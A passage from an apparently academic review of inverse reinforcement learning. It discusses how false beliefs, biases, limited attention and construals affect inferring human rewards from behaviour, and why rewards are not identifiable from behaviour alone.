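*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan, gives a more optimistic estimate of the damage and measures both errors on one scale, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the one the learner assumes. To calculate it, one divides each action's true probability by its probability under the model, takes the logarithm, and averages the results, weighted by how often the person takes each action, so a correct model has a divergence of zero.

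Their first theorem shows that a small error in the model of behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred reward. It covers any problem with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any set of observations. In each case, there is a possible person whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, in every situation and under every reward function, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Unlucky data doesn't explain the error, since the observed actions are the ones this person was most likely to take.

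The proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model only at the actions the learner observed. In one illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Her reward is higher for low numbers, but she greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. The learner observes only one number, which falls in that interval, and concludes that she likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived.

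They rule her out by assuming that policies are *strongly log-concave* in the reward. Roughly, as one reward rises, the probability of an action may rise and then fall, but it may not fall and then rise again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

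where c measures how sharply the logarithm of each action's probability curves as the reward changes. The bound is linear, so halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

Hong and colleagues admit that the assumption can fail in simple cases. In their three-by-three grid, going up is the best move when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Read literally, the assumption also fails if there is even one state where the reward doesn't affect what the person does, because the curve is then flat. Skalse and Abate object that the theorem requires a unique best-fitting reward function, which is rare in practice. They also object that it measures error by the numerical distance between rewards, since two rewards can be close while ranking policies in opposite orders.

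Next, Hong and colleagues work out how much divergence each error can cause. If the person has false beliefs about the dynamics,

divergence ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Δ is the largest difference between believed and assumed dynamics, measured in the same way as Viano and colleagues' d. If the person is short-sighted, with a discount factor γ* where the learner assumes γ,

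divergence ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 and an assumed discount factor of 0.9, the first bound is 8 × 0.05 / 0.01, or 40, if Δ is 0.05, meaning that the person misplaces at most 2.5 percentage points of probability. If the person's actual discount factor is 0.8, the second bound is 8 × 0.1 / 0.02, which is also 40. Slightly wrong beliefs about probabilities and moderate short-sightedness therefore give the same bound, in the same unit, and the theorem on reward error applies to both in the same way.

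Both upper bounds are 40, which is very loose. If someone always took the same one of four actions and the learner thought they chose at random, the divergence would be only log 4, or about 1.4. The equal bounds are therefore little evidence that the actual damage is equal.

Hong and colleagues simulated people on three small grids, each with a distant goal, a nearer waypoint worth 1 point, and lava to avoid. The learner had to infer the goal's value, which was 3, from a range of 1 to 4. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated that chance and headed for the goal even when the route was dangerous. Others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint. For both biases, small divergences between the learner's model and the person's actual behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward, and these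 errors grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

On one of the grids, a false belief of a given size led to a larger reward error than on the other two. It also led to a larger divergence in behaviour, so the divergence predicted the learner's reward error better than the size of the false belief did. This is the best empirical support for the view that there is one error.

But the same divergence could accompany opposite mistakes, because it has a size and no direction. A learner that assumes people are accurate and far-sighted would tend to overestimate how much the overconfident people value the goal and underestimate how much the short-sighted ones do.

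Hong and colleagues repeated the test on Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged the engines' sideways acceleration, and others had not finished learning the game. Small divergences again went with small errors.

Finally, the researchers recorded ten people playing the game. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled play, then gave the learner a series of models ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred the pad's position.

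This suggests that a learner can improve without anyone diagnosing the cause of people's errors. Nobody had to decide whether the players had a wrong idea of gravity or were too slow to act on a correct one, because the imitation reproduced the consequences of either. But the evidence is limited, because the target was a single program standing in for ten people, the models moved towards it by design, and the learner had only one number to infer. The researchers also knew where the pad was when they recorded the play, and they could not make such a record for values that nobody knows in advance.

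### Cases that resist sorting

Some common biases are hard to place in either category. One is the *illusion of control*, in which people overestimate their influence over random events, as they often do. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, represent it by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If n is 2, a commuter with an 80 per cent chance of a bus plans as if the chance were 94 per cent. As n grows, she comes closer to treating the most likely outcome as certain. Chan and colleagues call this an irrationality, but in their equations it is a wrong transition function, which is also what a commuter with an old timetable has. Hong and colleagues use the same formula as an example of false internal dynamics.

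If n is less than 1, the formula makes the probabilities more even. With n at 0.5, a 1 per cent chance counts as about 9 per cent. This resembles *probability weighting*, a pattern described by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people give unlikely outcomes more weight than the odds justify. One person may buy a lottery ticket because they think the odds are better than they are. Another may quote the odds correctly and still be swayed as if they were better. The same value of n describes both people, though it seems natural to say that the first has a false belief and the second a flawed way of deciding. If that value describes them both whatever prize is on offer, they have the same g.

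Optimism is harder still to classify. Chan and colleagues model an optimist as someone who inflates the probability of an outcome according to how good it would be. At a moderate setting, if a coin toss pays 1 point for heads and nothing for tails, the optimist gives heads a probability of 0.73. If tails pays instead, the optimist gives tails that probability. The optimist's beliefs about the coin are false, but they also depend on the reward. Reddy and colleagues' two-stage method would therefore carry the wrong beliefs over to new tasks.

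People who are still learning what they like raise a different problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone using a recommendation system who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. When this user picks a romance, they may have a false belief about their own taste, or they may be sensibly experimenting. Any false belief would be about the reward itself, so it has no obvious place in either the map or the decision rule.

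The paper compares two assumptions about such a person. The first is only that their choices improve enough for the average loss per choice to shrink towards zero. An observer can then learn what the person likes best, but is not guaranteed in general to learn anything else. Someone who watches only thrillers might love them and be indifferent to all other films, or might enjoy every genre equally.

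The other assumption is that the person follows the exponential rule, using estimates of their own reward that become accurate over time. The observer can then recover the strength of each preference, because the person still chooses less-liked films at a rate that reflects how much they like them. The observer's total error is at most the sum of two terms. The first comes from estimating what the person currently thinks they like, and the second from the person's remaining mistakes about what they like. When those mistakes fade at a typical rate, the first term is slightly larger.

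The sum's separation of the two sources of error depends on the assumed decision rule. The paper notes that the exponential rule does not model learning or exploration. If the user tries romances to find out whether they like them, a learner using this rule would attribute the experiment to noise or a mistaken estimate. Hong and colleagues avoided the question in their simulation of unfinished players because they needed only the difference between the player's policy and the assumed one.

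These cases weaken the claim that every error is naturally one kind or the other, but clear cases still differ. Someone relying on an old timetable plainly has a false belief, and someone can heavily discount the future without having one.

### Separate places in one formula

One can accept that the learner uses a single function from values to behaviour and still say that the function has parts. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer an unusually general formula. They treat demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off as choices that say something about a person's reward. The probability that the person chooses c is

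P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in a set C. C is the set of options the person chose from. The *grounding function* ψ turns each option into the robot behaviour it stands for, r is the reward of that behaviour, and β is the usual rationality parameter.

Suppose someone presses a button to switch off a robot when they could have left the button alone. The grounding function maps pressing the button to the robot carrying on until that moment and then staying still, and maps leaving it alone to the robot finishing what it was doing. The robot can then infer that the person preferred the first course of events to the second.

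The formula unifies the sources of evidence, but an error can still occur in different parts of it. If a person overlooks an option, their C is smaller than the learner assumes. If they misunderstand what the button does, they attach a different ψ to it, and if they press it by accident, the learner should model them with a lower β. Jeon and colleagues themselves warn that assuming a particular C is risky when nobody has shown the person an explicit list of options, because the learner may get C wrong.

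Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. Their simulated people always chose the best route they had considered through a grid containing lava and a goal. The robot used the same formula but assumed a different set of routes. For 24 cases of each type, the researchers calculated how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the correct set. A negative loss means the wrong set happened to help.

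| Routes the robot assumes | Did the person consider the best route? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's, and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's, and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's, and more | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's, and others | No | 2.059 |

The first two figures are exact opposites because a person who considered the best route chooses it in either case, so exchanging the robot's set for the person's turns a loss into an equal gain. When both arrangements are equally likely, the average loss is zero.

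The last row is far worse because the person's choice may then be the worst route in the robot's set. The robot infers that the person likes long routes and lava, when the person wants to avoid both and reluctantly chose the least bad option. The average is imprecise because a few very large losses dominate it, including one of 24.7. The shopper who sees only the flashy packet of peanuts has the same problem. Her set contains only that packet, which is the worse of the two options in the robot's set.

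Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake, in which the person assumed that a route must end at the goal, while the robot treated the goal as one feature among others. The person therefore never considered a route that avoided the lava but did not end at the goal, and instead gave a long demonstration that ran through lava. The robot lost 0.666 as a result, even though its set of routes differed from the person's by only one route.

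These results give a reason to keep C separate from β, since an error in C can make the robot update in the wrong direction, while an error in β changes how strongly it updates. However, all five rows of the table are errors in C, and they range from harmless to disastrous, so knowing which part of the formula is wrong is not enough to predict the damage. Freedman and colleagues also didn't measure how far the person's behaviour diverged from the model, and that divergence might have predicted the losses just as well.

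### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues divide the behavioural model more finely. They begin with the Bellman update, the step that a perfect planner repeats until its estimates of long-run value V stop changing:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′))

Each bias changes one part of this line. Replacing the maximum with a softer average makes the person choose noisily. Changing P produces the illusion of control, optimism or pessimism. Changing r can make losses count for more than gains, though this is mathematically the same as giving the person different values. Lowering γ makes the person short-sighted. Replacing the sum of present and future reward with something closer to a maximum makes the person judge an experience by its best moment.

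The equation supports both sides of the dispute. All the biases are departures from one rule, and Chan and colleagues call all of them irrationality, including false beliefs about P. But each bias has its own place in the equation, and in their simulations it mattered whether the learner assumed the right one. When it treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. When it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it often did much better than with the noisy model. It also did better than with the noisy model when it knew that a person was short-sighted but assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a fixed planning horizon instead of a low discount factor.

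A rough diagnosis was often useful even when the details were wrong, which counts against treating all misspecification as a single quantity to reduce. But the useful categories were specific biases, such as short-sightedness or optimism, and there were more than two of them.

A bias that the learner models correctly can even make a person's values easier to infer. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges the same way however much they care about speed, so the learner cannot tell how much they care. A driver who plans less far ahead swerves off the road to overtake the car in front if they care a lot about speed, but merges normally if they care less. In the simulation, the learner began with four equally likely reward functions. The probability it gave the true one typically stayed at about 0.25 after it watched drivers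 who planned seven steps ahead, but rose to about 0.50 after it watched drivers it knew planned only three steps ahead.

Noise can help for a similar reason. A perfect chooser always picks the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 point or 2. With β at 1, a noisy chooser picks it 73 per cent of the time when the gap is 1 point and 88 per cent when it is 2, so enough choices reveal the size of the gap. In simulations with small random environments and 30 observed steps, Chan and colleagues found that every bias they tested, except the one that distorts gains and losses, could be more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. The most informative was a form of optimism, followed by a distortion of probabilities and then ordinary noise.

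The first two of these change the person's picture of the world, and the third changes how they choose. In either case, behaviour is informative when it varies with what the person wants. But only a learner that knows the bias precisely can gain from it. Chan and colleagues found that the loss from using the wrong model was generally far larger than the differences between one correctly modelled bias and another.

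## The view that limited rationality produces the construal

Neither of these views explains why Alice and her neighbour picture the city differently. Psychologists who study planning attribute at least some of the differences to limited attention. On their account, keeping details in mind takes attention, so people use it for the details that matter most to their plans, which makes a construal itself the outcome of a decision.

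The account belongs to a wider approach called *resource rationality*, which assumes that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, use it to work out the best ways to plan for someone who cannot consider every possibility. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* proposes that people adopt subgoals because they reduce the work of planning each action. The same reasoning can be applied to the construal, the picture of a task that people use to plan.

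### What a construal is worth

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022) presents a theory called *value-guided construal*. It starts with a list of causes and effects that a person could take into account. In a living room, the list might include that the couch blocks the way and that pulling the coffee table moves it. A construal is any selection from the list. The person finds the best plan for the room as construed, then carries it out in the real room. Someone who thinks about the table but ignores the couch may pull the table backwards and stumble.

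The theory gives each construal c a score:

value of c = U(π_c) − C(c)

π_c is the plan that looks best under the construal, and U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real situation. C(c) is the mental effort the construal takes, which Ho and colleagues set equal to the number of causes and effects in it. An ideal planner with limited attention would use the construal with the highest score. For mazes, a shorter article with the same title gives a simple test, under which an obstacle belongs in the construal if removing it would change the best route.

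Banerjee and colleagues, who use the theory to infer people's habits of attention, illustrate it with a driver overtaking on a highway. One car is ahead, another is in the passing lane, and a third is parked at the roadside. Suppose a driver who attends only to the car ahead makes a plan worth 60 points, because it risks a collision in the passing lane. Attending to both moving cars yields a plan worth 90, and attending to the parked car as well doesn't improve it.

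| Cars the driver attends to | Value of the plan | Score if each car costs 1 | Score if each car costs 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 59 | 25 |
| Two | 90 | 88 | 20 |
| Three | 90 | 87 | −15 |

When attention takes little effort, the driver represents two cars. When it takes a lot, perhaps because the driver is exhausted, representing only one is best. The road and the driver's wishes are the same in both cases. The switch happens when the effort penalty is 30 per car, which equals the value that representing the second car adds to the plan.

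Now suppose a learner puts the cost at 25 when it is 35. This error about the driver's mental resources leads the learner to assume that the driver has considered a car that the driver is ignoring. If the driver pulls out in front of that car, the learner may infer that the driver likes danger. The mistake in the rationality model has produced a concept mismatch, so the two errors need not vary independently.

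Rane and colleagues, who build on this theory, describe concept mismatch as "a form of misspecified *inverse* planning". Inverse planning means inferring people's goals from their actions, using a model of how they plan. On this description, a mistake about someone's concepts is one kind of mistake about how they plan.

The construal also depends on what the person wants. If the driver cared twice as much about the outcome, the three plans would be worth 120, 180 and 180. Subtracting 35 for the effort of attending to each car gives scores of 85, 110 and 75, so the driver would now attend to the second car. What people overlook is therefore weak evidence about what they value.

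This affects Alice's case, because the learner that allowed an even chance of her not knowing about the open building did so whatever her tastes were. But someone who loves the bakery has more reason to look for a way in. Suppose the chance of not knowing is 0.3 for a person who prefers the bakery and 0.8 for one who prefers fast food. After the same three trips, the probability that Alice prefers the bakery is 0.71 instead of 0.81. The learner's answer is still right, but it should be less sure of it.

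### Whether people simplify in this way

Ho and colleagues tested the theory with online participants, who steered a blue dot through mazes. Each maze had a black cross in the middle, several blue obstacles and a goal. In the model, the planner lost one point for each step it took and one for each obstacle it represented. An obstacle was therefore worth representing if ignoring it would add more than about one step to the route. With seven obstacles, there are 128 possible construals. A program found the best plan for each construal, scored that plan in the real maze, then calculated how likely a nearly ideal planner would be to represent each obstacle.

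In the first experiment, 161 people each completed twelve mazes and rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The researchers divided the 84 obstacles into those the model was more likely than not to represent and the rest. This division matched people's awareness fairly well, with an effect size of 0.52, which is conventionally considered large. Another 162 people had to plan in advance because the obstacles disappeared when the person took the first step. The theory again predicted which obstacles people were aware of.

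An obstacle near the route might be memorable simply because people pass it. Ho and colleagues therefore tested another 156 participants on mazes designed so that some obstacles affected the choice of route but lay far from the best route. Half of these participants saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which was correct. The theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

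Two control groups answered the same questions without planning. One, of 88 people, looked at the same patterns while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other, of 80, retraced earlier participants' routes by collecting "breadcrumbs". Even after the researchers accounted for what these groups remembered, the theory helped predict what the planners remembered. In a different version, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and the theory predicted which ones they uncovered and for how long. It also remained a significant predictor on all nine measures when the researchers included ten alternative predictors, such as distance from the goal.

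This is good evidence that people keep in mind the details that matter to their plans. It is weaker evidence for the claim about the tired driver, because these experiments were not designed to vary how much attention people could spare. Ho and colleagues list the effects of time and computation costs on construals among their open questions. The theory predicts the switch from two cars to one, but these studies did not show anything like it.

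### Simplifications that outlast their use

A person may also keep a construal that no longer suits the situation. In the psychologist Karl Duncker's candle problem, people receive a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and have to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people miss this because they think of the box only as a container. They accept the solution when they see it, so they don't lack the relevant knowledge.

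Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, explain such failures by adding a cost for switching from one construal to another. They used the kind of maze with notched blocks that Rane and colleagues later adapted. According to Mark Ho's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the notches were of little use in the early mazes but provided shortcuts in later ones. People learned to ignore the notches, and tended to keep ignoring them when the shortcuts would have helped. In two preregistered studies, with 377 and 294 adults, a model that included both costs accounted for people's good and poor routes and their reaction times.

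These mazes are closer to Alice's situation than the earlier ones, because overlooking a notch makes an open route seem blocked, whereas overlooking an obstacle does the opposite. Ho's everyday example is a building in a city, which most people treat as a solid object to walk around because they seldom have a reason to go through one.

Switching costs make the construal depend on a person's history. Suppose watching each car takes 1 point of the driver's attention, and the driver is used to watching only the car ahead. Adding the car in the passing lane would raise the score from 59 to 88. If the switching cost is more than 29 points, the driver will keep watching only the car ahead. Another driver with the same attention and wishes who had learned on busier roads would watch both cars. Banerjee and colleagues similarly suggest that people who have driven a lot in North Dakota learn to look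 out for ice, while people who drive mainly in southern California may not.

One might object that any construal can be made to look rational by adding a suitable cost. The reaction times partly guard against this, because the model had to explain how long people took as well as where they went. But a learner that saw only the later mazes would see someone take a long way round, and nothing in those mazes would explain why.

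### How much of this is a decision

Some simplifications seem to come from how eyesight works. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2025), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed awareness ratings from Ho and colleagues' first two experiments and tested 35 new participants while tracking their eyes. When people were aware of an obstacle, they tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, and less aware of obstacles far from it. This was true even after the researchers controlled for how much each obstacle mattered to the route.

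People came closer to the ideal construal when the relevant obstacles were mostly on the left or mostly on the right of the maze. Some people habitually concentrated on one side, whether or not the relevant obstacles were there. The researchers modified value-guided construal by averaging each obstacle's predicted importance with that of neighbours within three squares. The modified version fitted the ratings better in all three data sets, although in the new set the improvement appeared only in mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides.

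A defender of the theory could reply that obstacles close together take less effort to attend to, and that the theory's measure of effort should reflect this instead of just counting obstacles. That seems reasonable, but a learner would then need information about a person's visual habits as well as their general capacity for attention. It is also unclear how much people lose by departing from the ideal. The new participants finished mazes faster on trials where their awareness matched the original theory less well. But they nearly always did well, so the task could reveal little about how much a poor construal hurts performance.

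Treating the construal as a choice raises a deeper problem. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) point out in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that calculating a construal's exact value requires considering the full situation, which takes more effort than planning with every detail in the first place. To work out that the open door is worth noticing, Alice would already have to know that it is open. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by saying that their calculation describes the ideal result and leaving open how people reach it.

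Chen and colleagues propose that people build the construal while they plan. In their model, the planner begins with little more than the start and the goal, imagines a route one step at a time, and looks a short way ahead. The planner adds any obstacle found in the way to the construal. The planner may later forget obstacles that have not been needed for some time, and never compares one construal with another.

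The researchers tested this model on Ho and colleagues' data. In two experiments with hidden obstacles, its predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with how often people uncovered each obstacle, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. These experiments may favour a step-by-step model, because people had to uncover the obstacles one at a time. In a memory experiment, the two models did almost equally well, at 0.95 and 0.93.

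The models differ most clearly when two routes look equally promising but one is blocked further along. An ideal planner always represents the obstacle, because it determines which route is better. In Chen and colleagues' model, a person represents it only if they happen to start by imagining the blocked route. Limited memory and attention still produce the construal, but as a by-product of planning, and the person doesn't decide what to leave out.

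### Cases that limited attention does not explain

Limited attention could explain a mismatch that would disappear if people had unlimited attention. With unlimited attention, the driver would have no reason to ignore the car in the passing lane, and Duncker's participants could consider every use of the box.

Rane and colleagues mention people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. If nobody has told them, effortless attention would not help. The view can cover some cases of ignorance if we count the effort of finding things out. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the building is open, and reaching the bakery would be worth 2 points more to her than the fast-food shop. Trying the door is then worth 0.1 points on average, so she has good reason not to bother if the effort would lose her 0.2 points. But this works only if she has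 considered the possibility, and someone who has never heard of a benefit cannot weigh the chance of receiving it against the trouble of applying.

Rane and colleagues also give the example of a driver's blind spot, which falls between these cases. The driver cannot see the other car without turning to look, but knows that a car might be there. Limited attention could explain why the driver didn't check.

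The view is less convincing for concepts that a person never acquired. Value-guided construal selects from a list of causes and effects that the person already has, without explaining where the list comes from. A visitor who has never come across a bike lane could study the painted line for as long as she liked without learning what it means. Limited time and memory may also restrict which concepts people learn over a lifetime, but what they learn also depends on where they live and what others teach them. A model of how carefully the visitor plans today's walk would not show whether she has the concept.

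When the learner lacks a distinction that a person uses, the person's limited rationality does not cause the concept mismatch. The robot would have misunderstood the woman who pushed its arm away even if her attention had been unlimited and her reasoning perfect, because its designers had left out a distinction she used.

Ho and colleagues assume that a simplified task has the same utility function as the real one, so simplification does not change what the person wants. Some errors about rationality also have nothing to do with construals. A procrastinator, for example, may understand the task accurately and still put it off. The view therefore explains an overlap between the two kinds of error, mainly where someone leaves out details they could have considered.

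### One cause and two stages

Even within this overlap, one can reply that a cause is different from its effect. In value-guided construal, an outer calculation selects the construal and an inner one finds the best plan for it. Once the construal is fixed, the effort of attention has no further effect on the plan. One driver might ignore the car in the passing lane because attending to it takes effort, while another cannot see it because a lorry is in the way. If both want the same things and plan equally well, they will make the same plan.

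The two parts also appear separately in the learner's calculation:

P(behaviour | R) = Σ P(behaviour | R, T̃) × P(T̃ | R, k)

The sum runs over the possible construals T̃, and k is the cost of attention. The first probability describes how a person with reward function R acts on a given construal, and the second describes which construal that person is likely to have. Rane and colleagues keep this division in their method, even though they describe a conceptual mismatch as misspecified planning. Their likelihood takes the construal as given and does not include the cost of attention.

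Ho and colleagues also treat choosing a construal and planning with it as separate stages. When they fitted a version of their theory to the experiments, they gave each stage its own noise setting, so a person could be careful at one and careless at the other. They describe construal and the search for a good plan as "complementary mechanisms", because a person can simplify a problem and also take shortcuts in solving the simplified version.

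This reply is convincing if people settle on a construal before they plan and the effort of paying attention affects only the construal. A learner that knew the construal could then infer what the person wants without knowing why they had simplified the situation that way. Usually, though, the learner has to estimate the construal, and a wrong k leads it to give the possible construals the wrong weights. The stages are still separate, but an error about the person's mental resources affects the learner's inference about what they want through the construal.

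The reply is weaker if Chen and colleagues are right. In their model, a habit of trying the straightest route first affects both the plan and the obstacles the person notices along the way. One can still list what the person had in mind at the end, but they did not have that construal before planning began. A model that held the construal fixed while changing how the person plans would therefore describe a process that never took place.

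The errors can also occur together when the stages are separate. A tired driver might overlook the car in the passing lane, which changes the construal, and also think fewer moves ahead, which belongs to the rationality model. A learner that assumed the driver was alert would be wrong about both for the same reason.

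## Whether behaviour alone can separate them

The three views first disagree about whether an observer could tell the two errors apart from what people do. If the errors are separate, enough behaviour of the right kind should show whether someone has a false belief or a flawed way of choosing, but if they are one wrong model, there may be no such fact to find. The view that limited attention produces the construal also depends on the answer, because applying it requires an estimate of how much effort attention takes for that person.

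The commuter's behaviour at the bus stop is ambiguous even to a learner that already knows she only wants to get home. Suppose she waits for the bus 71 per cent of the time. She may know the timetable and have a β of 0.6. She may have a β of 1 but think that the chance of a bus in the next ten minutes is 0.5 instead of 0.8. Or she may know the timetable, have a β of 1, and be more patient than the learner assumed, with a discount factor of about 0.944 instead of 0.9. All three explanations predict the same behaviour at this stop, so the learner could not tell them apart however many mornings it watched her there.

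### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A learner that knows the person's entire policy π, and so can predict every action, still has to find a pair for which p(R) = π.

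Any reward function is compatible with the person's policy π, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and returns π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Acting on a guess is also risky, because whatever policy the machine adopts, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible, and the person's behaviour doesn't exclude that reward function.

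Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't identify a person's values from behaviour just by preferring simple explanations, as scientists do. They give three pairs of planner and reward function that are simple, fit any policy and are plainly wrong.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
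| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants only to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Dislikes everything they do, and does it for that reason |

The simplicity of a pair is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function gives π. A few more lines of code then turn π into any of the three pairs in the table, so none of the three needs a program much longer than the one for the simplest pair that fits.

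Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would accept as correct is much more complicated, because it would have to record how strong each bias is in each setting. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is the weaker part of their argument. An accurate account of someone's wants and biases is surely complicated, but so is their behaviour, and the account might still be the shortest way to generate it. Similarly, one could write the whole history of the universe into either its laws or its initial conditions, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to physics.

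This objection doesn't help with a more basic case. If we start with the correct planner and reward function, reverse the sign of every reward, and make the planner act on the negative of whatever reward function it receives, the behaviour stays the same. The program is only slightly longer, so a preference for simplicity gives the learner little reason to choose between what a person wants and the opposite. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help either, since the reversed pair matches the original in all of them.

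### Adding the construal

Armstrong and Mindermann treat false beliefs as one of the things that make a planner irrational. To ask whether behaviour can distinguish a wrong construal from a wrong rationality model, we have to make the construal a separate input to the planner and write the policy as p(R, T̃). The learner then has three unknowns, p, R and T̃. Alice's three trips, one to the bakery and two to the fast-food shop, fit all of the following.

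| What Alice prefers | What she thinks about the building | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery | It is locked | Goes to the place she prefers, if she thinks she can reach it |
| The bakery | It is open | The same, except that she never cuts through buildings |
| Fast food | It is open | Usually goes to the place she prefers, but lapsed once |
| Fast food | It is locked | Goes to the place she likes less, if she thinks she can reach both |
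| Neither | Either | Makes these trips regardless |

The first two rows give her the same tastes and differ only in whether her belief or her way of choosing keeps her out of the building. Gong and Zhang pointed out that any combination of preferences and beliefs can fit behaviour when the decision process is unknown. So while the planner is unrestricted, behaviour gives no evidence about the construal either.

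Restricting the planner recovers some information but not always enough. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a full house and would lose only if her opponent had four tens. That hand is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and, judging by the odds, believe he doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and, judging by his manner, believe he does. Her call is rational under both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact opposites, because each assumes a different belief about his hand.

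The obvious remedy is to watch her play when she knows his cards. Alice's trip through open streets was informative for the same reason. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how the player reaches her decision. If she were a computer program, one could check whether the program estimates its chances from the cards or from his behaviour, provided its variables meant what their names suggest. Nobody can yet read a person's reasoning this way.

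### Counting the unknowns

Economists reach a similar conclusion by counting. Rawat and Rust compare the number of quantities in a standard model with the number that behaviour reveals. If |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, then

unknowns = 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

observable choice probabilities = |S|(|A| − 1)

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 431 unknowns and 30 observable probabilities. Only 30 probabilities are counted, rather than 40, because the four in each state add up to 1. The unknowns are the discount factor, 30 values for the rewards and 400 for the person's beliefs about what each action leads to. The 400 is a little too high, because the ten probabilities that follow each action in a given state must also add up to 1, but that still leaves 360 unknowns for the beliefs.

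More than 90% of the unknowns are therefore beliefs. None of the unknowns describes the decision rule, because the count assumes the exponential rule. Even a learner that knew exactly how people turn values and beliefs into choices would have far too little information to recover both.

### A reward that fits every policy

Even a learner that knows the person's beliefs and discount factor cannot recover the rewards. Rawat and Rust show this with a trivial estimate:

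r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

The reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If the commuter waits 82 per cent of the time and walks 18 per cent, waiting has a reward of −0.20 and walking −1.71.

To see why this fits, we need the version of long-run value that these models use. With β = 1, it is

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

where the sum is over the actions available in s. This is a smoothed form of the maximum. Suppose for a moment that V is 0 everywhere, so that the future adds nothing to any action. Then Q(s, a) is just log π(a | s), and its exponential is π(a | s). These probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so V is indeed 0 everywhere. The exponential rule then gives back exactly the policy that the learner observed. The trick works for any policy that gives every action some probability, however foolish or well informed the person is.

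Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function that fits a given policy. With β = 1, they all have the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v assigns any number at all to each state, and turns out to be the person's long-run value V. The logarithmic reward is the case where v is 0. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards, 30 observable probabilities and 10 free choices of v. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this gap remains however much data the learner has. Researchers often close it by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), for example, adds a normalising condition that selects one reward function from the set.

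The choice of reward function matters once the dynamics change. If the bus company cancels the service, a commuter who wants to get home will start walking. The logarithmic reward predicts that she will still wait 82 per cent of the time, because it attaches value to waiting itself and none to getting home, so V stays at 0 whatever the actions lead to. Other reward functions in the set would give different predictions, although they all predicted the same behaviour while the buses were running. Rawat and Rust add that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function in the set, so this ambiguity doesn't make every forecast unreliable.

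### Assumptions that break the tie

Assuming rational expectations removes the most unknowns, because an observer can estimate the real probabilities from what happens after each action. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers who make this assumption and restrict the rewards in certain ways can even identify the discount factor, which is part of the rationality model. But the assumption rules out concept mismatch in advance. A learner that applied it to Alice would assume from the start that she knows the door is open.

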